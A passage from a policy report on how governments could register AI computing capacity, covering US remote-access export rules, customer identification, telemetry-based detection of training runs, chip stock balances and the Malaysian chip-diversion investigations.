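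The data centre's operator may not know about the company in Shanghai, however. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to find out what their customers' customers are doing. Until they do, an operator could check every account holder and find nothing to declare. Supplying models to a restricted company is even harder to trace, because a customer might sell access to a model through an ordinary online subscription, and the operator would see only servers running it.

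### Exemptions

An exemption does not necessarily create a gap in the records. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be built and used only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems that include generative models do not qualify.

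A company that uses this exemption has to file a report with BIS, so the agency learns that a restricted company is renting the chips. It would not learn this if the exemption were automatic. But BIS cannot tell from the report whether the company's description of how it uses the chips is true, since the same chips that rank videos could also train a language model.

The exemption for the United Arab Emirates looks weaker on reporting. In July 2026 Commerce approved the country's government and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The announcement included investment commitments but no monthly report of the kind BIS later required for the five countries. The worldwide limit on computing for restricted companies still applies in the Emirates, so an approved company would need a licence to rent them more than 12 million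 TPP, but BIS would not see its other customers.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies are in effect temporarily exempt. They have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. The duty applies to any centre that provides a "significant volume of compute power", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that BIS did not define this. The obvious reading is 12 million TPP, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) takes it that way. If BIS meant a lower figure, a data centre already renting 500 H100s to a restricted company would need a licence to continue, while a new one could do the same without a licence.

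A data centre could also end its contracts with restricted companies before the deadline and never apply. Its earlier rentals would then go unrecorded, unless they broke the older control and the companies involved followed BIS's suggestion to report themselves.

### When the customer's name is missing

Under most reporting rules, a provider that does not know who owns its customer can leave the field blank, and the authority receives a record with no identified owner. The November rule counts a missing answer against the seller.

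Before shipping, an exporter must obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks to show that it has no "knowledge" of a restricted use. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The checks must cover whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use. The exporter must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping.

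This gives data centres a strong reason to identify their customers, since one that doesn't may be unable to buy chips. But it has a limited effect on the public record, because exporters only have to keep the information and be able to produce it, so most of it stays in their files unless BIS requests it. If an exporter cancels a sale because an uncooperative data centre is too risky, there may be no licence application either, and the data centre can look for a less careful supplier. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs faces no questions from exporters, although the licence requirement still applies to it.

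### What BIS would and would not record

The cases below assume that every company complies, and that BIS uses the 12 million TPP threshold throughout.

| Computing use | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|
| A restricted company rents 5,000 H100s in Germany | A licence application |
| It rents 700 H100s at a German site with 10,000 | Nothing |
| It rents 5,000 H100s in Germany only for product recommendations | A report claiming the exemption |
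| It rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia | Nothing under this rule |
| An American cloud company installs 20,000 new chips in Thailand and rents them to Thai firms | Monthly reports of the chips, normally without the renters' names |
| A German company rents 20,000 chips in Germany | Nothing, though the chip seller keeps records of the data centre's customer checks |
| An American developer trains a model on 100,000 of its own chips in Texas | Nothing |

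The rule would thus record large rentals by restricted companies outside the United States, and deliveries of chips to five countries. It would miss almost all the computing that American and European companies use at home, including the largest training runs by American developers. That suits its purpose of keeping computing from China and other embargoed countries, but the combined licences and reports would give officials a poor estimate of how much AI computing exists or what people use it for.

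### A short list of large providers, or everyone

A government that wanted a fuller register would have to decide how many companies to include. One view is that a short list would be enough. Heim and colleagues argue that a few firms provide most large-scale computing, and Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to meet the criteria of its 2024 reporting proposal. If five companies owned 800,000 of the invented country's 1,000,000 chips, their declarations would cover 80 per cent of capacity, and the authority could inspect each company every year. Adding the owners of the other 200,000 chips might mean dealing with a hundred more companies, many without a compliance department, to cover a quarter as much capacity.

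The evidence for this view is weaker than its popularity suggests. Heim and colleagues wrote their description in 2024, when there were fewer specialised AI cloud companies. Commerce estimated how many companies were above a very high threshold, but not their share of all chips. Even if a few companies own most of the chips, many others may use them. A large provider can declare all its chips and still know only that a reseller rented 50,000 of them, so a short list of providers gives a much better record of capacity than of customers.

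The opposing view is that the computing an authority most needs to know about may be run by small, foreign or self-hosted operators. The November rule is evidence that officials take this seriously, because BIS issued it in response to Chinese companies renting chips from data centres in third countries and set the threshold at the equivalent of only 758 H100s.

A register that covers 97 per cent of computing capacity could still miss a dangerous project as large as a frontier training run. Such a run would take 29,000 H100s, which is 2.9 per cent of the hypothetical country's chips if those are all H100s. With B300s, the developer would need only about 8,600 chips.

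Customers can also move to providers that are not on the list. Suppose the short list covers 80 per cent of capacity and the customers of concern are at first spread evenly, so that 80 per cent of them use a listed provider. If half of those move to unlisted providers to avoid attention, the list covers only 40 per cent of the customers of concern, though it still covers about 80 per cent of capacity.

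The argument for including small operators also has limits, because even a small operator needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model. A few hundred chips in an office basement cannot produce a frontier language model in any useful time. At 700 watts each, 29,000 H100s would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling, and in May 2025 BIS had already told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

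Smaller clusters could still be enough for other dangerous work. Biden's 2023 order set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, which a cluster of 758 H100s could reach in 37 hours at peak speed, or about four days at 40 per cent of peak. A short list of the largest providers would therefore be a poor way to watch for biological models, though it would be reasonable for the next frontier language model.

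The rules could cover more than 15 companies without requiring a full declaration from every company that runs its own servers. Large providers could file full declarations, while smaller operators filed a short form with their number of chips and their owner. Chip sellers could report deliveries, as the November rule already requires in five countries. Extending the delivery reports to every country, including the United States, would also record new chips bought by self-hosted operators, which don't rent out chips and so wouldn't appear on a list of cloud providers.

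## Counting the computing and naming the customer

A company that has to file a declaration can take about half the entries from its billing system. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days and trains one model on them. A full declaration of that rental would have eight entries.

| Entry | In the example | Where the provider gets it |
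|---|---|---|
| Chips rented | 10,000 | Allocation records kept for billing |
| Hours | 2,160 per chip | The same records |
| Peak speed | 10^15 operations per second | The chip's specifications |
| Share of peak achieved | 40% | Chip counters or power readings, if the provider collects them |
| Total operations | 3.1 × 10^25 | A calculation from the four entries above |
| Type of workload | Training | The customer's own statement, which usage data can test |
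| Customer | The account holder | Sign-up and payment details |
| Owner of the customer | A parent company or a controlling individual | Documents that the customer supplies |

The entries become less reliable further down the table. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the billing record of what hardware they used and for how long, but note that customers can fake much of their identifying information.

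### Converting chip-hours into operations

Regulators write their thresholds in operations, and providers bill in chip-hours. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a threshold in total operations partly because providers can convert one into the other:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

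Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It stays well below 100 per cent in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the example gives:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

A provider that knows only the rental hours does not know the utilisation. It can assume 100 per cent and report an upper bound, which here is about 7.8 × 10^25, two and a half times the true total.

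Using an upper bound adds unnecessary records to the register but does not lose any. With a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations, a run that used 5 × 10^24 at 40 per cent utilisation would be recorded as 1.25 × 10^25. Guessing the utilisation can lose records. If a rental could have delivered 3 × 10^25 operations at peak and the provider assumes 30 per cent utilisation, it calculates 9 × 10^24 and files nothing. If the chips actually ran at 45 per cent, the total was 1.35 × 10^25 and should have been reported. A form that asked for both the upper bound and the estimate would avoid this, provided that the threshold applied to the upper bound.

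Peak speed also needs a definition. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so one provider could declare about twice as much computing as another with identical rentals. Published estimates vary for similar reasons. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, which implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip. At the 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion, the same run would take about 38,000 chips.

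Providers can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and providers can also track data moving through a chip's memory, traffic between machines and power use. None of these gives an exact total. Power does not rise in proportion to the work done, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives only an upper limit on the undeclared computation consistent with a power record. Even an exact count of operations would give only an upper limit for a training run, since some of the operations may belong to other work.

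The developer can calculate the total a second way. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for developers, distinguishes a hardware-based method, which works like the formula above, from one based on the model's architecture. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, so a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about:

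6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations

The provider cannot do this calculation, because it knows neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens. An authority with both the developer's and the provider's figures could compare them. If the developer declared 8 × 10^24 and the provider measured 3.1 × 10^25 on the same chips, the difference might come from failed experiments, unrelated work or a second model that nobody declared, and the authority would have a reason to ask about it.

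In the EU, only the developer has to produce a figure for the computing used to train a model. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* (Mondaq) adds that developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks and keep a record of how they made their estimate. The AI Office therefore has no figure from the cloud provider to compare with the developer's.

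### One run at four providers

Developers have ordinary reasons to train a model at more than one site. The largest training runs now draw well over 100 megawatts, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites projections of five gigawatts or more by 2030, which few sites could supply alone.

If the developer in the example buys its computing equally from four providers, each supplies 2,500 chips and measures about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. Each total is below 10^25, so a register with that threshold receives no declarations, even though the whole run used 3.1 × 10^25 operations and no provider made a mistake or broke a rule.

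If the providers reported upper bounds, each would file 1.9 × 10^25 and all four records would reach the register. But they would look like four separate medium-sized jobs until someone noticed that they belonged to the same customer. A shared customer identifier makes it possible to connect them. Any two of the four measured totals add up to about 1.6 × 10^25, so with the identifier the authority would see that the customer had passed the threshold even if two of the providers never filed.

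In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) describe a procedure for detecting "structuring", a banking term for splitting a payment to keep each part below a reporting limit. Each provider first compares its jobs with limits on total operations, speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three limits is "training", a job above one or two is "potentially training", and the rest are "non-training". The authority then collects all of one customer's possible training jobs. It separately adds up those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and marks the customer for inspection if a combined figure is too high.

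For this to work, providers have to declare jobs far below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening from 10^24. At the same ratio, a threshold of 10^25 would mean screening from 10^23, which 39 of the example's chips could reach in 30 days at peak speed. Many universities and start-ups rent that much. The authority would therefore hold records on many ordinary customers to find a few large ones, although it would need only a few figures about each customer.

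Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer that uses several providers in turn may run at the speed of a frontier project at each of them, even if no single job lasts long enough to cross the threshold. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring use below the threshold because it would show trends that no individual report reveals.

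Adding up a customer's jobs can also mislead. A company that trains four unrelated models at four providers produces the same set of records as a company that trains a single model across all four. The combined total is only an upper limit on the computing used to train any one model, so the authority has to ask the customer before it records a breach.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but that it would become harder if large models could be trained with very little communication between sites. A more immediate weakness is that their procedure assumes the customer identifier it starts from is correct. It also assumes that providers report to a central body or to one another, which Seferis and Fist acknowledge happens only in part. Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* proposed that the government run an information-sharing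 programme between providers.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can see, without reading a customer's code or data, which hardware the customer reserved, how long it was in use, which machines could communicate with one another, how much data entered and left, and how much power the machines drew. Six providers told Heim and colleagues, in interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, that companies often already collect technical data about clusters and individual machines to improve their services.

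A sealed part of the chip that certifies what ran there might one day let customers prove facts that these records leave out, such as which data went into a model, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters for computation, which would give an authority more confidence that a report came from the hardware in question.

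Confidence in the readings matters most when the provider and the developer are the same company. A cloud provider controls the machines its customers rent, so it can generally trust its own readings from them. If Google or Meta reports on its own training, the authority has to trust software that the company controls, and that software might report a customer's job accurately but misreport the company's own. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips expose only limited trusted readings.

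### Telling training from inference

A threshold for training runs also requires the provider to know that a job is training. The main alternative is inference, the everyday use of a finished model to answer questions. In 2024 Heim and colleagues suggested that providers ask the customer and then check the answer against usage data. They expected a frontier training run to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. The research they cited had reached about 95 per cent accuracy, mostly on workloads the researchers had run themselves. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer.

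Accuracy has improved since. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips report without slowing down, such as power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it also worked on types of chip absent from its training data. It succeeds partly because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same text. After the model processes the text, training works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step.

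The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other work. Most jobs in a register would not be training, so even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs and 50 of them are training. At these rates the classifier would flag 49 of the 50 and 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of the flagged jobs would not be training. However, the published rates come from 30-second samples, and a provider could watch a job for days before deciding. Runs across several chips were easier to recognise than runs on one, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of them even when the researchers had disguised them. The largest of these runs used only eight chips, far fewer than a frontier run.

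Disguised workloads are still the main weakness of these methods. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the hardest ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, because the operator's software could falsify the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings they told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. An improved detector caught at least 98 per cent of disguised training, and the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A company that wants to hide its training from a probe therefore needs more time or more chips, but the authority has to install and guard the probe.

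In the newest experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one chip drew during declared work and then looked for anything that did not match. The method needs no examples of training. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the completeness of the reference recordings. When Kimpson recorded only text generation and left out idle chips, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97 per cent of idle time, so the inspector would soon have noticed the omission. Another error was harder to notice. The recordings that set the alarm level included idle time, but those that taught the monitor what permitted work looks like did not, and the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors can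 expose that fault by running known training and checking for an alarm, but the test does not reveal every fault. In particular, it may not reveal training that took place while they were making the recordings.

Both probe studies used one chip in a laboratory, but a colocation landlord usually has only the meter for a whole hall or building. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that this pattern is harder to detect at a facility meter than at the chip.

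Even a perfect classifier would need a legal definition of training. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of development, a model generates large numbers of answers and then learns from them, and generating answers is inference. Suppose 70 per cent of the computing in the example went on generating answers. A provider that counted only the rest would calculate 9.3 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, and would file nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the boundary between training and inference as the two become more alike. Until a rule settles whether generating these answers counts as training, a provider's declaration should give the customer's total computing as well as the part it classed as training.

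### Naming the customer

A record can have the right number of operations and still be useless for tracing who ran them. Registers of government contracts have a similar problem when supplier numbers are missing. In computing, the problem has five main causes, and a different know-your-customer (KYC) step addresses each.

| Cause | What the register contains | KYC step |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The company that bought the chip-hours in bulk | The reseller checks its own customers and passes on their names and hours |
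| Shell company | A genuine company with no visible business | The provider identifies and verifies the individuals who control it |
| Parent ownership | A subsidiary | The provider records the ultimate parent and its headquarters, and updates them after a sale |
| Confidentiality clause | A blank or a code | Contracts allow disclosure to the authority, or the authority accepts a code that it can trace |
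| Inconsistent names | Several apparent customers | The provider records a company registration number |

Modern proposals for these steps date from 2023, when Egan and Heim adapted banks' checks on their clients. They wanted providers to keep records of their largest customers and report any that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. They also wanted the checks to confirm that an account belonged to a legal entity, in case an AI system tried to acquire computing for itself.

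In January 2024, the Commerce Department's customer-identification proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), turned part of this into draft rules for foreign customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department proposes KYC AI rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that both American providers and their foreign resellers would have needed a written identification programme. Including resellers matters because only they deal with the final customer. The export rule of November 2026 also covers customers' customers.

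Identifying the customer takes more work when it is a shell company, since a provider can confirm a company's name and address without learning who is behind it. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owner. This is affordable for very large rentals. The 21.6 million chip-hours in the example would cost the customer about 43 million dollars at an assumed price of two dollars each, so an investigation costing 50,000 dollars would add about 0.1 per cent.

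The answer also depends on what counts as an owner. The 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 per cent of it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud services compliance scrutiny on foreign access to US infrastructure*. If a start-up had five equal shareholders, none would hold 25 per cent, and its provider would have to judge whether any of them had substantial control. The November rule instead depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A provider could have complete records under the first definition and still not know where the parent is based, so a register that serves both purposes needs separate fields for the individual and the parent.

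When a customer's identity is confidential, the provider knows the name but has promised not to disclose it. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to tell customers that the government might receive their identifying information, which would have resolved the conflict with confidentiality before the customer signed. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting a customer identifier instead of a legal name. An authority could then add up a customer's computing without knowing who it was, and ask for the name only if the total justified it. But if each provider issues its own codes, the four jobs in the example will still be counted as the work of four customers. Legal names cause the same problem if one provider lists "Northfield AI Ltd" and another "Northfield Artificial Intelligence Limited". A registration number fixes both problems, as long as every provider uses the same numbering system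 and the authority can convert the number into a code where secrecy is necessary.

American cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers in June 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS thought they probably did collect some customer information, especially from large users, but considered this informal practice a poor substitute for a formal scheme. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS had supported, could lead to such a scheme. If BIS issued rules under the bill, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These rules would not necessarily cover domestic customers.

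The main objection to wider checks is the burden on ordinary customers. The 2024 proposal covered all foreign customers, however small, and Heim and colleagues report criticism that this would do little against hackers while harming privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. They and Egan favour checking only customers who use frontier-scale computing, which keeps the number of checks small. But if checks begin at 10^25 operations, none of the four providers in the example has to verify its customer, and the authority has no reliable name or number for linking the four records and adding up the smaller jobs. Identity checks therefore have to begin at the lower screening level, even if a detailed investigation of ownership can wait until a customer's combined total is large. A basic check could consist of taking a registration number and searching the public company register.

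## Finding chips and data centres that nobody declared

Identity checks work only on providers that file declarations. To find a building or a batch of chips that nobody declared, an authority has to use records that the operator does not write, such as a chip seller's order book or a grid company's list of connections. Six kinds of these records could help.

| Record | What it can detect | Main error | Who holds it |
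|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought how many chips, often by serial number | The buyer may move or resell them | Chip designers, server makers, distributors |
| Customs entries | Servers entering and leaving a country | Broad product codes and false declarations | Each country's customs office |
| Power connections | Sites big enough to hold many chips | Power use does not give the number or type of chips | Grid companies and landlords |
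| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling plant and substations | Nothing inside the building is visible | Image companies and governments |
| Site inspections | The chips actually on the floor | Operators with notice can prepare | The authority, or a seller with a right to visit |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | A chip that is offline cannot answer | The chip's maker |

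### The stock balance

An authority can combine several of these records in one subtraction:

imported − re-exported − retired − declared = unaccounted for

Suppose a country has imported 100,000 AI chips. Customs officers have recorded 8,000 leaving again, owners have scrapped 2,000, and operators have declared 72,000:

100,000 − 8,000 − 2,000 − 72,000 = 18,000

The country should have 90,000 chips, so 20 per cent of them are unaccounted for.

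The number of unaccounted chips is a small difference between large numbers, so a small error in any of them can change it a lot. If the true import figure is 95,000 rather than 100,000, an error of 5 per cent, the unaccounted chips fall from 18,000 to 13,000. Chips still in their boxes on the filing date also count as unaccounted for, unless the form covers stock in storage.

The formula assumes that the country doesn't make AI servers, but Malaysia does. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that Super Micro's new lines in Johor can ship up to 5,000 server racks a month and that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles racks there. If chips arrive as parts and leave inside finished servers, customs may record them under different codes, and the balance will wrongly count them as still in the country. A Malaysian authority would also need the assemblers' shipping records.

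A larger problem is that a chip running in an undeclared building and a chip smuggled abroad look the same in the balance, because neither is in the register or the export records. Telling them apart takes other evidence. Undeclared buildings matter most to a government that wants to know about training at home, while smuggling matters most to an export-control agency.

### Sales records and customs entries

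A seller's records can link a single machine to its buyer. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data centre, to a buyer in Malaysia. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Its records ended at delivery, so they could not show the move to Shanghai before somebody found the rack there.

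Customs records follow goods across borders but describe them loosely. Nvidia classes its servers under trade code 8471.50 and its separate accelerators under 8473.30, and Tom's Hardware notes that such codes do not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Many chips also cross borders inside phones, servers and other products, and the statistics record them only as those products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, estimates that the United States must import about 15 per cent of the world's chips on net, yet its official chip imports were only 40 billion dollars in a year when world exports were about 800 billion.

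Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal missing entries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because an exporter who needs a permit has more reason to lie than an importer in China. But some of the gap could have innocent causes, such as trade statistics treating Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Malaysia could record a sale to Hong Kong that China later records as an import from Malaysia.

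Any count based on the declared contents of shipments is wrong when the declarations are false. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers opened a shipment at Kuala Lumpur's airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as electronic components, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The officers linked the shipment to at least four other cases, with chips worth more than 100 million ringgit in all. The balance would have counted each of those chips as still in its last declared country.

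### Power connections and satellite images

It is hard to hide a large data centre's electricity supply, so a grid company's records are useful for finding buildings missing from the register, but much less useful for counting chips.

Take a site with a 100-megawatt connection. Its overhead ratio, the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, is 1.3, which leaves about 77 megawatts for servers. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and its B200 equivalent at about 14.3, or roughly 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The site could therefore hold:

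76,900 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 59,000 H100s, or 76,900 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 43,000 B200s

The smaller number of B200s would have about 64 per cent more computing power, measured in TPP. So even an exact power figure leaves a wide range of possible capacity if the authority doesn't know the chip model. The overhead ratio also adds uncertainty, since the site could hold 64,000 H100s at a ratio of 1.2 but only 51,000 at 1.5.

These figures are also upper limits. A site that draws 50 megawatts might have half the chips, or all of them running at part load. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that operators may import chips long before they switch them on, and concludes that reliable verification needs physical audits or a way to track individual processors.

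Power records can still help trace the 18,000 chips that the stock balance shows as missing. If they are H100s, running them would take about 30 megawatts, including overheads. A single building drawing that much power would stand out in the grid company's records. If the chips were spread over 60 sites, each site would draw half a megawatt, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial use. If no unexplained load appears anywhere, the authority has some reason to suspect that the chips have gone abroad or are sitting in a warehouse.

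Satellite images can reveal a new site before its operator files anything, since construction takes months and cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. An analyst can estimate the site's maximum power by comparing the cooling plant with the grid connection. But images do not show what is on the racks and are little use for a hall rented inside an existing building. Estimates of computing power from images, like those from power data, also depend on the type of chip. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

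### Inspections and location checks

An inspector can look for missing chips by checking a random sample of serial numbers. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips and 20 per cent have gone. If the inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random from the seller's list, the chance that all 20 chips are present is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, that chance rises to 82 per cent, so small losses are much harder to catch. The list has to come from the seller, because an operator that had moved chips would leave them off its own list.

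Advance notice makes inspections less reliable. In written testimony to the US House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited reporting that smugglers had deceived inspectors when they knew a visit was coming. The timing of a visit also matters. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates smuggling into China, describes a $120 million order large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

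A location check would let the authority test where a chip is without visiting the site. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. The check would catch a chip that had moved from Malaysia to China, but it could not tell a declared hall in Johor from an undeclared one next door. A slow answer could be due to distance or to network delays, and a chip with no internet connection cannot answer. The method also needs chips that can sign a reply with a key nobody has copied.

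### Malaysia's missing list

Malaysia is trying to build a register when the chips are already there. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits to export, re-export or tranship powerful American AI chips. It did not require permits to import them, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). The permits could therefore supply only the re-exports figure in the stock balance, and only for companies that obeyed the law.

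Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a disclosure law on 12 November 2026, acknowledging that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that operators would have to disclose how many chips they import, how much power the chips use, where their sites are, and the identities of operators and very large cloud customers. The government also intends to charge operators for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, which should discourage them from reserving power for chips that never arrive. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, nobody could match the declared chips with a seller's list.

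The duty would cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. This limit fits the law's purpose but complicates the power check. If a site holds 10,000 controlled chips and 10,000 others, it will declare only the first 10,000, but its meter will record the power used by all 20,000. An official will not be able to tell whether the undeclared chips are exempt or hidden.

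The government expects to table the bill in 2027. In late November, operators had still not given the ministry any details about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper this was understandable, because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He suggested making a confidential reporting channel the first priority.

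On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he had asked Washington for a list of the importers so that officials could create records and monitor whether the equipment moved on. He also urged Nvidia to share its buyers' names and its customer checks. Getting the names from Washington and Nvidia is probably the quickest way to fill the gap. Under the November 2026 US rule, BIS should learn of new deliveries to Malaysia from licence applications or monthly reports, and could pass the names on. Identifying who imported chips before the rule would still require the sellers' help.

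### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

One company's chips come close to a real stock balance. Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips across the company's sites. That leaves:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

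or 37 per cent of the imports. The calculation has the weaknesses of any balance, since some chips may have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia, among others, had carried out several inspections and reviews in the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. The ministry said in November 2026 that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing. Both statements could be true, because inspecting the chips at a site does not account for chips that never reached it.

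Malaysian officials gave different accounts of their inquiries within a few days. On 10 November Johari said that Malaysia had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix. By 13 November his ministry was working with customs to find out whether chips had left the country. On 14 November the home minister said that police had been looking into alleged chip diversion since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). He would not say whether they had found evidence.

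Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that on 18 November Johari said he had not yet seen documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that he wanted to see their shipping manifests. Manifests are a weak test, because a smuggler would either falsify them, as in the airport case, or not file them. Singapore is investigating whether servers that passed through on their way to Malaysia ended up somewhere else, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore.

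The US has since put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its entity list, which restricts exports to them. Malaysia's investment agency planned to advise every data-centre operator not to host these companies, according to Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit will be more convincing if an outsider checks the serial numbers against Nvidia's list.

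Business Times coverage also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. If so, those chips were in Malaysia all along, and a register of chips would count them correctly but would not include the customer's name.

### Estimates of diverted chips

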